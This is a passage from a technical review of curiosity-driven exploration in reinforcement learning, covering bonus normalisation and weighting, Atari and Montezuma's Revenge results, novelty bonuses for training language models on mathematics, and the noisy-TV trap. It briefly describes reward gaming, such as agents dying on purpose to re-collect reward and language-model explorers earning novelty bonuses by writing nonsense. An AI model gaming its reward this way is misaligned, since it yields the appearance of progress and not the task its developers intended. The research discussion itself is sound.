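Prediction error can be in the hundreds in one game and in the thousandths in another, and within a game it falls as the predictor learns. Both 2018 papers therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of bonuses.

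*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) found that multiplying the bonus by a constant did not work well, because the right constant changed during training. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested eight intrinsic rewards in Super Mario Bros and in a grid world with a locked door, with ten runs per setting. With almost all of them, agents failed to explore unless the researchers normalised the bonus.

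But normalisation can stop the bonus from fading as the environment becomes familiar. If the divisor shrinks along with the bonus, the agent's reward stays the same size. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, normalise within each batch of experience by subtracting the batch's mean error, dividing by its standard deviation and replacing negative results with zero. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 then become bonuses of 0, 0 and about 1.22. Errors of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 become the same bonuses, although they are a thousand times smaller. When Nguyen and Nguyen kept the weight on the bonus fixed, their agents received a roughly constant bonus throughout training. Normalising with a running average over a longer history preserves some of the fading, because the average adapts more slowly. If normalisation removes the fading, the designer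 has to reduce the weight on the bonus instead.

The images also need normalising, especially when a random network processes them. A frozen network can't adjust its weights to a dark game with little contrast, as a trained encoder can, so its features may hardly vary from one screen to the next. In the *Large-Scale Study*, a random agent first played for 10,000 steps, and the researchers used the mean and standard deviation of its observations to rescale all later ones. Burda and colleagues kept updating these statistics during training and limited the rescaled values to between −5 and 5. They rescaled the images this way for the target and predictor networks but not for the policy. RND can fail completely without this kind of normalisation. It scored zero in Mario when Yuan and colleagues only scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1.

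### Many copies of the agent

Curious agents learn more reliably when many copies play at once. The *Large-Scale Study* usually ran 128 copies. In Mario, 2,048 copies explored much further than 128 after the same number of updates, but this took far more play.

A curiosity bonus fades as a place becomes familiar, so the policy has to learn how to reach a new place before that happens. Running more copies of the environment gives the policy more experience to learn from in each update. But if the predictor also trained on all of that experience, it would learn faster too, and the bonus would disappear sooner. Burda and colleagues therefore gave the predictor only as much data as it would get with 32 copies. With 128 copies, it trained on a random quarter of the experience, and with 1,024 copies, on about 3%.

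### Curiosity that continues into the next game

Reinforcement learning code normally signals the end of an episode, and the return includes nothing after that point. This signal can reveal what the task is. In Breakout, the player has to keep a ball in play to destroy bricks, so an agent that gets 1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies will score well without any curiosity. A prediction-error bonus is never negative, so it also rewards an agent for making episodes longer. The *Large-Scale Study* removed the signal so that the agents' progress could be attributed to curiosity. Death then became an ordinary step to the first screen of the next game, and an agent avoided dying only if it already predicted that screen well and so earned little bonus there.

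Without the signal, the agent's return also includes bonuses from later games. To explain why this helps, Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is attempting a difficult move in a video game because she suspects it leads to a secret room. She will probably lose the game, but then she only has to play the opening again. Suppose the move works one time in five and leads to bonuses worth 30, while staying on the safe route is worth 8. If the return stops at death, the move is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the agent stays on the safe route. If the return continues and starting again is worth 5, the move is worth 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, so the agent tries it.

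Extrinsic returns still have to stop at the end of an episode. Otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this indefinitely. Burda and colleagues therefore let only the intrinsic return continue into the next episode. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, agents trained on curiosity alone found more rooms this way than when the intrinsic return also stopped. When the agents also received the game's reward, the advantage in rooms was smaller and the average score was about the same.

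### Separate value estimates and discount factors

PPO compares what happened after an action with what the agent could expect beforehand. A part of the network called a value head estimates the expected return from each state, and actions that lead to more than this become more likely. A single head is not enough when one return stops at the end of the episode and the other continues. But the total return is a sum, so two heads can estimate its parts:

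$$V(s) = V_E(s) + V_I(s).$$

The two parts can then have different discount factors. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for extrinsic reward and 0.99 for intrinsic reward. At a distance of 350 steps, a task reward keeps 70% of its value and a curiosity bonus keeps only 3%. Raising the extrinsic factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge, but raising the intrinsic factor as well made it worse, possibly because a distant bonus may have shrunk by the time the agent gets there. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on curiosity alone found more rooms with the higher factor.

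Two heads did slightly worse than one when both returns stopped at the end of the episode and had the same discount factor. But in Procgen-Maze, a maze game with sparse rewards, Yuan and colleagues found that agents with two heads outperformed agents that learned from the sum of the two rewards. The benefit was clearest when the maze was the same in every episode. Two heads are necessary for combining a return that stops at the end of the episode with one that continues, but whether they help in other cases seems to depend on the task.

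### Setting the weight on the bonus

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the normalised bonus counts relative to the task reward. Burda and colleagues multiplied the extrinsic reward by 2 and the intrinsic reward by 1, equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.5. The *Large-Scale Study* used 0.01 without tuning it. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), the best values ranged from 0.001 to 0.005 depending on the algorithm and environment, though the search used only a single training run. These weights aren't comparable because each applies to a bonus with a different scale, so anyone who copies a weight from a paper also has to copy the bonus and its normalisation.

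If $\beta$ is too high, the policy that earns the most total reward may do badly at the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top of the map. Dots in a corridor at the bottom moved to new random positions in each episode, so they kept generating an RND bonus. The corridor distracted the RND agent, which did worse at the task than an agent without curiosity.

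The range of bonus weights that work can be narrow. In the sweep in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a weight of 0.03 gave the best results, and at 0.1 learning collapsed in both network architectures tested.

If $\beta$ is too low, the agent may never find the reward. In a task with a penalty from the same 2026 paper, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with one reached it within the first few thousand. One of the two bonuses that worked was only 0.3 times as large as the penalty. In very sparse tasks, a high weight may be best. In two such scenarios in *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of agents, performance improved as the weight on the RND bonus increased across the range tested.

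No single weight is likely to suit every task. Chen and colleagues tried several weights in some Atari games and found none that consistently improved on RND's usual setting. Making the two rewards about equal in size helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge.

### Changing the weight during training

The usual remedy is to start with a high weight and reduce it on a schedule. Yuan and colleagues write this as

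$$\beta_t = \beta_0(1-\kappa)^t,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the starting weight and $\kappa$ the rate of decay. If $\kappa$ is one in a million, the weight halves about every 693,000 steps. The formula takes no account of what the agent has achieved. If an agent still hadn't found the vest in the Doom maze after 3 million steps, the weight would have fallen to 5% of its original value, although the agent would need the bonus as much as ever.

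Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the bonus's weight according to the agent's results. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on both rewards. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, EIPO gives the task reward more weight. Across 61 Atari games, EIPO with RND had a 65% probability of outscoring PPO without curiosity, compared with 49% for RND with a fixed weight. It also had a 59% probability of beating a version whose weight declined over training. In some games, such as Carnival, EIPO gave curiosity more weight late in training, which a declining schedule cannot do.

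Two methods from 2026 also use the task reward to set the bonus's weight. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the weight along an S-shaped curve as the team's return rises. Nguyen and Nguyen train a small network to choose a weight between 0.1 and 2 for each state so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. They tested this with the ICM and PPO on five grid-world tasks, with five runs each. On four tasks, agents learned faster and more consistently than with fixed weights. The fifth was a large empty room where the agent earned nothing until it reached the goal. Nearly all the returns were zero, so the network had no correlation to learn from, and the weight stayed close to its starting value. A method that learns the weight from task reward can't improve it until the agent finds some reward,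 but the agent needs curiosity most before then.

Capping the bonus has a similar limitation. In *CDE* (2025), a language model earns a bonus for writing answers to which it assigned a low probability, capped at a set fraction of the answer's task reward. The weight on the bonus also typically declines during training. The cap keeps the bonus from dominating, but an answer with a task reward of zero gets no bonus. In the Doom maze, the same rule would remove the bonus from every step before the agent reaches the vest.

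In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make a high weight on the bonus harmless by converting the intrinsic reward into a form that provably leaves the best policies for the task unchanged. Earlier conversions of this kind required the total discounted bonus to be the same whatever the agent did, but theirs lets it depend on the agent's actions. They report that this lets agents use curiosity more effectively in Montezuma's Revenge.

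Another option is to keep the novelty bonus separate from the task reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the task reward made a language model worse at mathematics. Training separate explorer models with an RND bonus raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 45.6 to 48.9. Part of that gain may come from extra training, since running the standard method for four times as many steps reached 47.3 without any bonus. With a bonus based on distance from the most similar earlier answers, the explorers reached only 47.4, almost the same as the longer run.

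## Measuring whether the bonus helps

A curiosity bonus can improve an agent on one measure and make it worse on another. Researchers mostly report how much of the environment the agent reached, how well it scored on the task, or how fast it learned something new afterwards.

Coverage, such as the number of rooms or game levels reached, is the most direct measure of exploration, but it doesn't show whether the agent can use what it found. Burda and colleagues count the rooms an agent finds over a whole training run, so a room it once entered by luck counts as much as one it can reach whenever it tries.

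The task score measures what the designer wants, but it leaves out any exploration that earns no points. An agent could walk through every room of the Doom maze and still score zero because it never touched the vest. A high score may also have causes other than curiosity, such as a better learning algorithm or more time playing.

How quickly an agent learns a later task matters most to anyone who trains the agent before choosing that task. But the result depends on which later task the researchers pick. For example, training on one level helped the Mario agents on some new levels but not on others.

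To find out whether the bonus helped, researchers have to compare the agent with the same learner trained without it, because beating random play shows only that the agent has learned something.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested curiosity as the only reward in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros, two 3D mazes, a two-player version of Pong and two simulated physics tasks. The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

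According to the paper's text, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. A caption in the appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. These percentages correspond to 32 to 36 of the 48 games. If curiosity made no difference, the agents would have an even chance in each game and would win about 24. They would win 32 or more only about 1.5% of the time. So the agents did learn to score, although random play is a weak baseline and a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

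In Pong, the score can be misleading and hardly reflects how well curious agents learned to control the ball. The curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned.

In Mario, the agent trained with 2,048 parallel copies discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Pathak and colleagues' earlier agent got stuck at a pit in the first level. The later agent trained about a hundred times longer and used a different learning algorithm, so a better bonus may not be why it got further.

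In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity did worse than chance. The researchers say this happens when the score has little to do with exploration or when the agent explores inefficiently.

They also tested curiosity together with a task reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, PPO alone never found the goal, while PPO with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The evidence from five Atari games with sparse rewards is weaker. They report an improvement in four of the games in the main text, but write in the appendix that the differences were not large. In Venture the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is the result if two of three runs score nothing and the third scores about 1,250. In Private Eye the average fell from about 5,020 to 3,037.

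### Do games reward novelty?

An agent that never sees the score can still learn to raise it. The researchers suggest this happens because game designers arrange challenges so that players keep meeting new things as they progress, which makes novelty and points go together. Breakout fits this account, since each brick the ball destroys earns points and leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks.

But survival could also explain much of the result. A curious agent avoids returning to a familiar opening screen, and in many games staying alive is enough to collect points. In Breakout, losing restores the full wall of bricks, so the agent should score under either explanation. To separate the two, researchers could change a game so that losing leads somewhere unfamiliar. The curious agent's score should then fall if the survival explanation is right. The study doesn't include this experiment or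 a comparison with environments that weren't designed for players.

Pong is evidence against a strong version of the explanation based on game design, since it is a successful commercial game in which curiosity and score diverged. The explanation is plausible for games that reveal new scenes as the player advances, but it gives no reason to expect the same result in a task not designed to hold a player's interest.

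### Random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Before 2018, the best method without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory had explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

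Burda and colleagues trained most of their RND agents for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at the Atari's 60 frames per second. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level and occasionally completed the level. The table gives mean final scores for this game and five others with sparse rewards.

| Game | PPO without a bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
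|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus clearly helped in the first three games. In Gravitar, RND did not consistently beat PPO, and in Pitfall! neither agent found any positive reward. The comparison with humans covers only the final score, since none of the players in the human average had a year of practice.

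More play raised the mean score in Montezuma's Revenge, which reached 10,070 with 1,024 copies of the game and about 16 billion frames. One run with only 32 copies, which Burda and colleagues trained for longer than planned, visited all 24 rooms and once scored 17,500. But single runs in this game are unreliable, because an early habit such as going left or right from the first room can determine the whole result. When the researchers repeated one of their best settings with ten runs instead of five, the average changed a great deal. They suspect this was due to such early choices and to small differences between versions of their code.

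Burda and colleagues also trained agents without the game's reward. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. In the setting with the most exploration, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agents earned points by collecting keys, which they needed to open doors to new rooms. They did not keep scoring at that level, because collecting the same key again earned little curiosity bonus. A graph of their average score therefore understates how much they explored.

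The last rooms were hard for a different reason. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which can open any one door. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate points for opening two easier doors. The RND bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle choices with short-term consequences, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over a long time.

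### The same bonuses on sixty games

The RND result compares one learning algorithm with and without the bonus on six games researchers picked for their difficulty. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, asked whether such gains carry over to the whole Atari collection. They added several bonuses, one at a time, to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, an older Atari algorithm. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual in the field, and then ran them on all 60 games for 200 million frames, with five runs per setting on the games they plotted individually.

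The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best but sometimes acts at random. The rate of random actions fell to 1% after the first million frames. The researchers also tested pseudo-counts, a bonus based on an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens, and Noisy Networks, which add adjustable noise to the agent's weights and use no bonus. The last column below counts the games in which each method's final score was higher than ε-greedy's.

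| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar | Private Eye | Venture | Wins in 60 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 780 | 1,999 | 26,039 | 1,592 | – |
| RND | 5,199 | 1,246 | 19,422 | 1,555 | 25 |
| ICM | 2,796 | 1,333 | 26,364 | 1,556 | 22 |
| Pseudo-counts (CTS) | 5,028 | 1,442 | 5,277 | 1,356 | 18 |
| Noisy Networks | 2,435 | 1,338 | 4,340 | 1,646 | 44 |

Every bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but the bonuses mostly didn't help in other games. Many of the differences in those games are too small to mean much, so the win counts are only a rough guide, but they don't show a general advantage for curiosity. Some of the losses were large. In Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, RND ended up with about the same score as pseudo-counts, an older bonus.

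Scores in Venture and Private Eye suggest that how much a bonus helps depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Burda and colleagues' PPO agent scored almost nothing in either game until it had the RND bonus. Rainbow, without any bonus, scored 1,592 in Venture and 26,039 in Private Eye, using about a tenth as many frames. Researchers classed such games as hard to explore because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly in them, but Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that stronger learners no longer do.

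Poor tuning could have caused the disappointing results, so the researchers retuned RND and pseudo-counts on five other games, Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Both bonuses then did better on those five games, but no better on easy games outside the tuning set. They still did much better than ε-greedy in Montezuma's Revenge. Training for a billion frames didn't change the conclusion. On the hard games, only RND in Montezuma's Revenge gained from the extra training.

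Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest a possible reason: Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it may already learn enough from a rare event without a bonus that sends it back to that event. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO has no such store, and in Chen and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, RND with a fixed weight had only a 49% probability of outscoring plain PPO across 61 games.

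The re-examination tests the RND bonus with far less play than Burda and colleagues used, and without their separate value estimates or the curiosity return that continues into the next game. It is therefore a fair test of whether adding the bonus to a good agent helps in general, but not of how well RND can perform at its best. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes RND as a strong exploration method but warns that seemingly small implementation choices can change the results substantially.

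Later systems scored much higher. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite 400,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge for Go-Explore (2019), which first searches for high-scoring sequences of play and then trains a policy to imitate them. Its search could return to saved game states, which the RND agents could not do. Agent57, a 2020 system from DeepMind, was the first to exceed the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. Its intrinsic reward includes an RND term. It trains a family of policies, each with its own fixed weight on the intrinsic reward, and a separate controller learns which policies to use during training.

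### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers now use similar bonuses to train language models to reason. Typically, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program gives a reward if the final answer is correct. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration in this setting comes mainly from randomness in how the model picks each token (a word or part of a word).

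A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on easy problems also narrows the model's range of solutions. The paper therefore measures both pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct. Pass@16 is closer to counting rooms, because it shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

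*CDE* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested two bonuses. One is the average surprise of the model's own tokens,

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(o_t),$$

where $p(o_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th token of an answer with $T$ tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus would be about 0.11 before scaling, and at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. No forward model is involved, and the bonus measures how unusual the answer is for the model, not how badly the model predicted its environment.

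With this bonus, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 50.6 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for GRPO alone. The model gained 2.5 points on each of two 30-problem sets from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is less than one extra problem per attempt at a set. The higher average depended on reducing the bonus's weight during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2, the same as without the bonus.

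The bonus also had an effect that the average score doesn't measure. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This difference disappeared as ordinary training continued, but it remained in training with the bonus.

The other bonus in *CDE* is closer to epistemic uncertainty. Several value heads, each trained on a different sample of the data, estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and the bonus measures how much they disagree. The bonus fell during training as similar answers became familiar. With 16 heads, the average score was 48.6, compared with 46.5 for ordinary PPO, while two heads gave almost no gain. Dai and colleagues also tried counting how often the model had written similar answers, but their method put most answers into the same few groups, so the counts could not distinguish familiar reasoning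 from new reasoning.

To measure novelty, Hu and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They reward a correct answer for its distance from earlier answers to the same problem. Compared with GRPO, this bonus alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. Their full method, which has a second component, did better still on that model, but on a different model it raised pass@1 only from 57.9% to 58.9%.

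A bonus can also depend on how unlikely an answer is under a frozen copy of the model. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses this to reward unusual correct solutions. Because the frozen copy never learns, the bonus for a given solution stays stable throughout training. The drawback is that the agent loses the push to move on that it would get from an ordinary curiosity bonus, which shrinks as things become familiar.

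RND has done less well when researchers add it directly to a language model's reward. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, the predictor learns to match fixed random networks that take in the language model's internal activations. The model's answers became more varied, but it got slightly worse at mathematics and lost some of the general abilities it had before training. The reward covered only mathematics, so training could not detect the loss of general abilities. The researchers also trained separate explorer models and used their correct solutions to train another model. Even there, they gave the bonus only for correct answers, because otherwise an explorer could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

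There is less evidence for models that act over many steps. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) found that an RND bonus did worse than plain GRPO for a coding agent. They got better results by having the model write a short strategy before each action and making those strategies more varied. This agent solved 73% of its training problems, compared with 64% for the best alternative. The original model solved only 69% when given 2,048 attempts at each problem, so the agent had learned to solve some that the original model never did. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that searches for information also improved less with a novelty bonus than without one, but a hardware problem cut the bonus run short and the researchers treat the result as only indicative.

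The mathematics results come from small models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters), and most gains are two to four points. A bonus that requires a correct answer can help a model find more ways to solve a problem it already solves sometimes, but it can't guide the model to its first success. For problems the model never solves, Hu and colleagues use the second component of their method, which restarts from the part of a failed solution where the model was least uncertain. On its own, this component raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2.

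## How unpredictable noise captures a curious agent

A prediction-error bonus normally fades as a place becomes familiar. But if what happens there is random, the error stops shrinking before it reaches zero, and the agent can keep earning a bonus as long as it stays. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never stops watching. When OpenAI announced random network distillation, it compared the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

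### Why the bonus never reaches zero

Suppose the next observation is a single number $X$ with mean $\mu$, and the forward model predicts $c$. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (\mu-c)^2.$$

Training moves $c$ toward $\mu$, which removes the second part. The first part, the variance of $X$, doesn't depend on the prediction, so even a perfect forward model, which predicts the mean exactly, leaves the agent with an average bonus equal to the variance. If the observation has several features, their variances add up.

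The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* defines the bonus more generally as surprisal, $-\ln q(X)$, where $q(X)$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities $p$, the expected bonus is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(X)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random it is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can remove only the divergence, so with a perfect model the expected bonus equals the entropy.

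Variance and entropy can rank sources of noise differently. A screen that shows 0 or 10 at random has the same entropy as one that shows 0 or 1, but its variance is 25 instead of 0.25. An agent with a squared-error bonus, such as the ICM's, will prefer noise that causes large changes in its features.

### A room and a screen

Suppose an agent can visit a room that it can learn to predict, or watch a screen that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. The squared error for the room starts at 1 and halves with every visit, while the error for the screen stays at 0.25, as with the fair coin described earlier.

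| Visit | Bonus in the room | Bonus at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

From the fourth visit on, the room pays less than the screen. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total values of staying in each place are

$$\text{screen: } \frac{0.25}{1-0.99} = 25, \qquad \text{room: } \frac{1}{1-0.99\times 0.5} \approx 2.$$

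At first the agent still explores, because a new room gives four times as much reward as the screen. The noise becomes a problem when new rooms are hard to reach. Suppose the rooms never run out, but to get from one to the next the agent has to walk down a familiar corridor that gives no reward. Three visits to a room give 1.75 in total. If the walk takes four steps, the agent averages 0.25 per step over the seven steps, the same as it gets from the screen. If the corridor is any longer, the agent earns more by watching the screen than by exploring.

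### Watching noise can be the best policy

A better learning algorithm wouldn't make this agent leave the screen, because staying there maximizes its reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove a result of this kind in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They describe a machine with a display and an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told about the alarm. The display shows a digit that the agent controls and a color set by a new coin flip each time. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it.

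The agent's reward is the surprisal of each observation, and it predicts as well as possible from what it has seen. On the first step, the reward averages 2 bits in both modes. In inspection mode, one bit comes from the answer about the alarm, which is equally likely to be yes or no, and the other from a random color. In play mode, both bits come from a meaningless label, one of four that are equally likely. After that, the display gives 1 bit every second step in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. With a discount factor of 0.99, these later bits add up to about 50. The alarm can't make up the difference, because an agent that already knows whether it will ring finds it less surprising.

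Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor below 1, every policy maximising this bonus skips the inspection. They built the environment to expose the problem, and their proof covers the best policies for the bonus, not what an agent would learn in practice. But it does show that making the forward model more accurate is not enough to solve the problem.

### Traps in a world without chance

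Burda and colleagues listed four causes of prediction error, and randomness is one of them. The causes differ in what happens to the error when the agent keeps returning to the same situation.

| Cause of the error | Example | Does the error fall with more visits? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training on similar data | a room the agent has just entered | yes |
| Randomness in the answer | the screen with a fair 0 or 1 | no, once the model predicts the mean |
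| Missing information or too simple a model | a lamp on a hidden timer | no, once the model has done its best |
| Training that misses the best solution | a network that forgets one room while it learns another | not reliably |

Missing information can trap a curious agent even when nothing in its world is random. Suppose a lamp is always on for ten steps and then off for ten, and the agent sees the last four frames. If those frames include a change, the agent can tell where the lamp is in its cycle and predict the next frame. If all four look the same, the lamp could be at any of the last seven steps of its current phase, and only the final one is followed by a change. The best forecast therefore gives a change a probability of 1/7, which leaves an average squared error of about 0.12. This happens 70% of the time, so the agent gets an average reward of about 0.086 per step forever, or 8.6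 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. That is more than four times the room's value. An agent that saw the last ten frames could learn to predict the lamp perfectly and would soon get no reward from it.

A model that is too simple has the same effect. Suppose another lamp lights up when exactly one of two switches is up. The agent can see both switches, but its forward model can only add up weighted inputs. If all four settings of the switches are equally common, the model's best guess is always 0.5. Its squared error is then 0.25, the same as for the coin-flip screen, although a slightly larger network could learn the rule perfectly.

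Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the outcome, as with the screen. Bias is the error that remains because the model can't represent the pattern, as with the switches. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which data the model happened to train on, and more data would reduce it. The agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error, which can be large even when the variance is small.

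### Noise that is there and noise that the agent sets off

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise, such as a television that is already on, from action-triggered noise, which the agent causes, for example by pressing a button on a remote control. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) makes a similar distinction. The distinction matters most for inverse-dynamics features, which the ICM uses, because they can filter out state noise but may preserve noise that the agent triggers.

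Static on a wall doesn't help the encoder infer the agent's last action, so the encoder can leave it out. This is how the ICM agent could find the vest with 40% of its screen covered in noise.

But suppose the agent is in front of a television and can either do nothing or switch to another channel at random. The picture is the only clue to which action it took. If two channels had the same features, a switch between them would look like doing nothing, so the encoder has to give every channel different features. The forward model then has to predict which channel comes next, and with three or more channels it can't, even though the agent's action is one of its inputs. Training the inverse model has therefore put the noise into the feature space.

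Other action-triggered noise doesn't have to end up in the features. If doing nothing replaces the game screen with a random photograph, the inverse model only needs to recognise that the picture is a photograph. An encoder could keep that one fact, which is perfectly predictable from the action, and drop the rest. But an encoder that keeps all the details of the photograph can have an equally low inverse loss.

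Experiments suggest that encoders can't be relied on to drop these details. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained agents in Super Mario Bros and Space Invaders with curiosity as their only reward. In some runs, the agents had an extra action that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs from the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Agents with inverse-dynamics features did better than agents that predicted pixels when this action was unavailable, but they were vulnerable to the noise when they could use it. Hou and colleagues compared both kinds of noise in a 3D maze with three rooms. One version had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and another showed a random photograph whenever the agent chose the idle action. The established methods they tested explored less in the noisy versions, especially when the idle action caused the noise.

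Hou and colleagues measured a large drop in exploration in Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached. They also made a version with an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. With inverse-dynamics features, coverage averaged over five runs fell from 90.9% in the original task to 12.8% in the version with the extra control. But noise may not explain the whole drop, because the agent can't explore while the car is frozen. An agent that used the extra control at random would lose time too, and the published comparison doesn't include an agent without a curiosity bonus to show how much.

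### A television in the maze

The *Large-Scale Study* had not observed agents getting trapped in its games, so it deliberately added a trap to a nine-room maze in which curious agents usually learned to reach the goal every time. The trap was a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. The agent could also move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it, in addition to the curiosity bonus. In the study's maze experiments, 32 copies of the agent played at once, and the policy learned from 512 steps at a time so that it could make quick use of a rare success.

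The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, though some runs eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers report this only as learning curves, which average three runs by default, and don't state how many runs recovered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the trap exists, but it tells us little about how often agents escape it.

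They don't explain why some agents recovered, but the screen example suggests a reason. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that $\beta$, the weight on the bonus, is 0.01. Watching the screen forever is worth 0.25, while a goal $n$ steps away is worth about $0.99^n$, which is more than 0.25 if $n$ is less than 138. Once the agent has reached the goal a few times by luck, it can learn that leaving the screen is worthwhile. Until then it has no such reason to leave, so the noise delays the first success. If $\beta$ is above 0.04, watching the screen is worth more than even a goal one step away, so finding the goal gives the agent no reason to leave.

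### A controller that repeats the last action

The agent's own controls can also add noise. Burda and colleagues ran their Atari agents with "sticky actions", meaning that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers do this because the games themselves involve little chance, so an agent could otherwise memorise a fixed sequence of moves.

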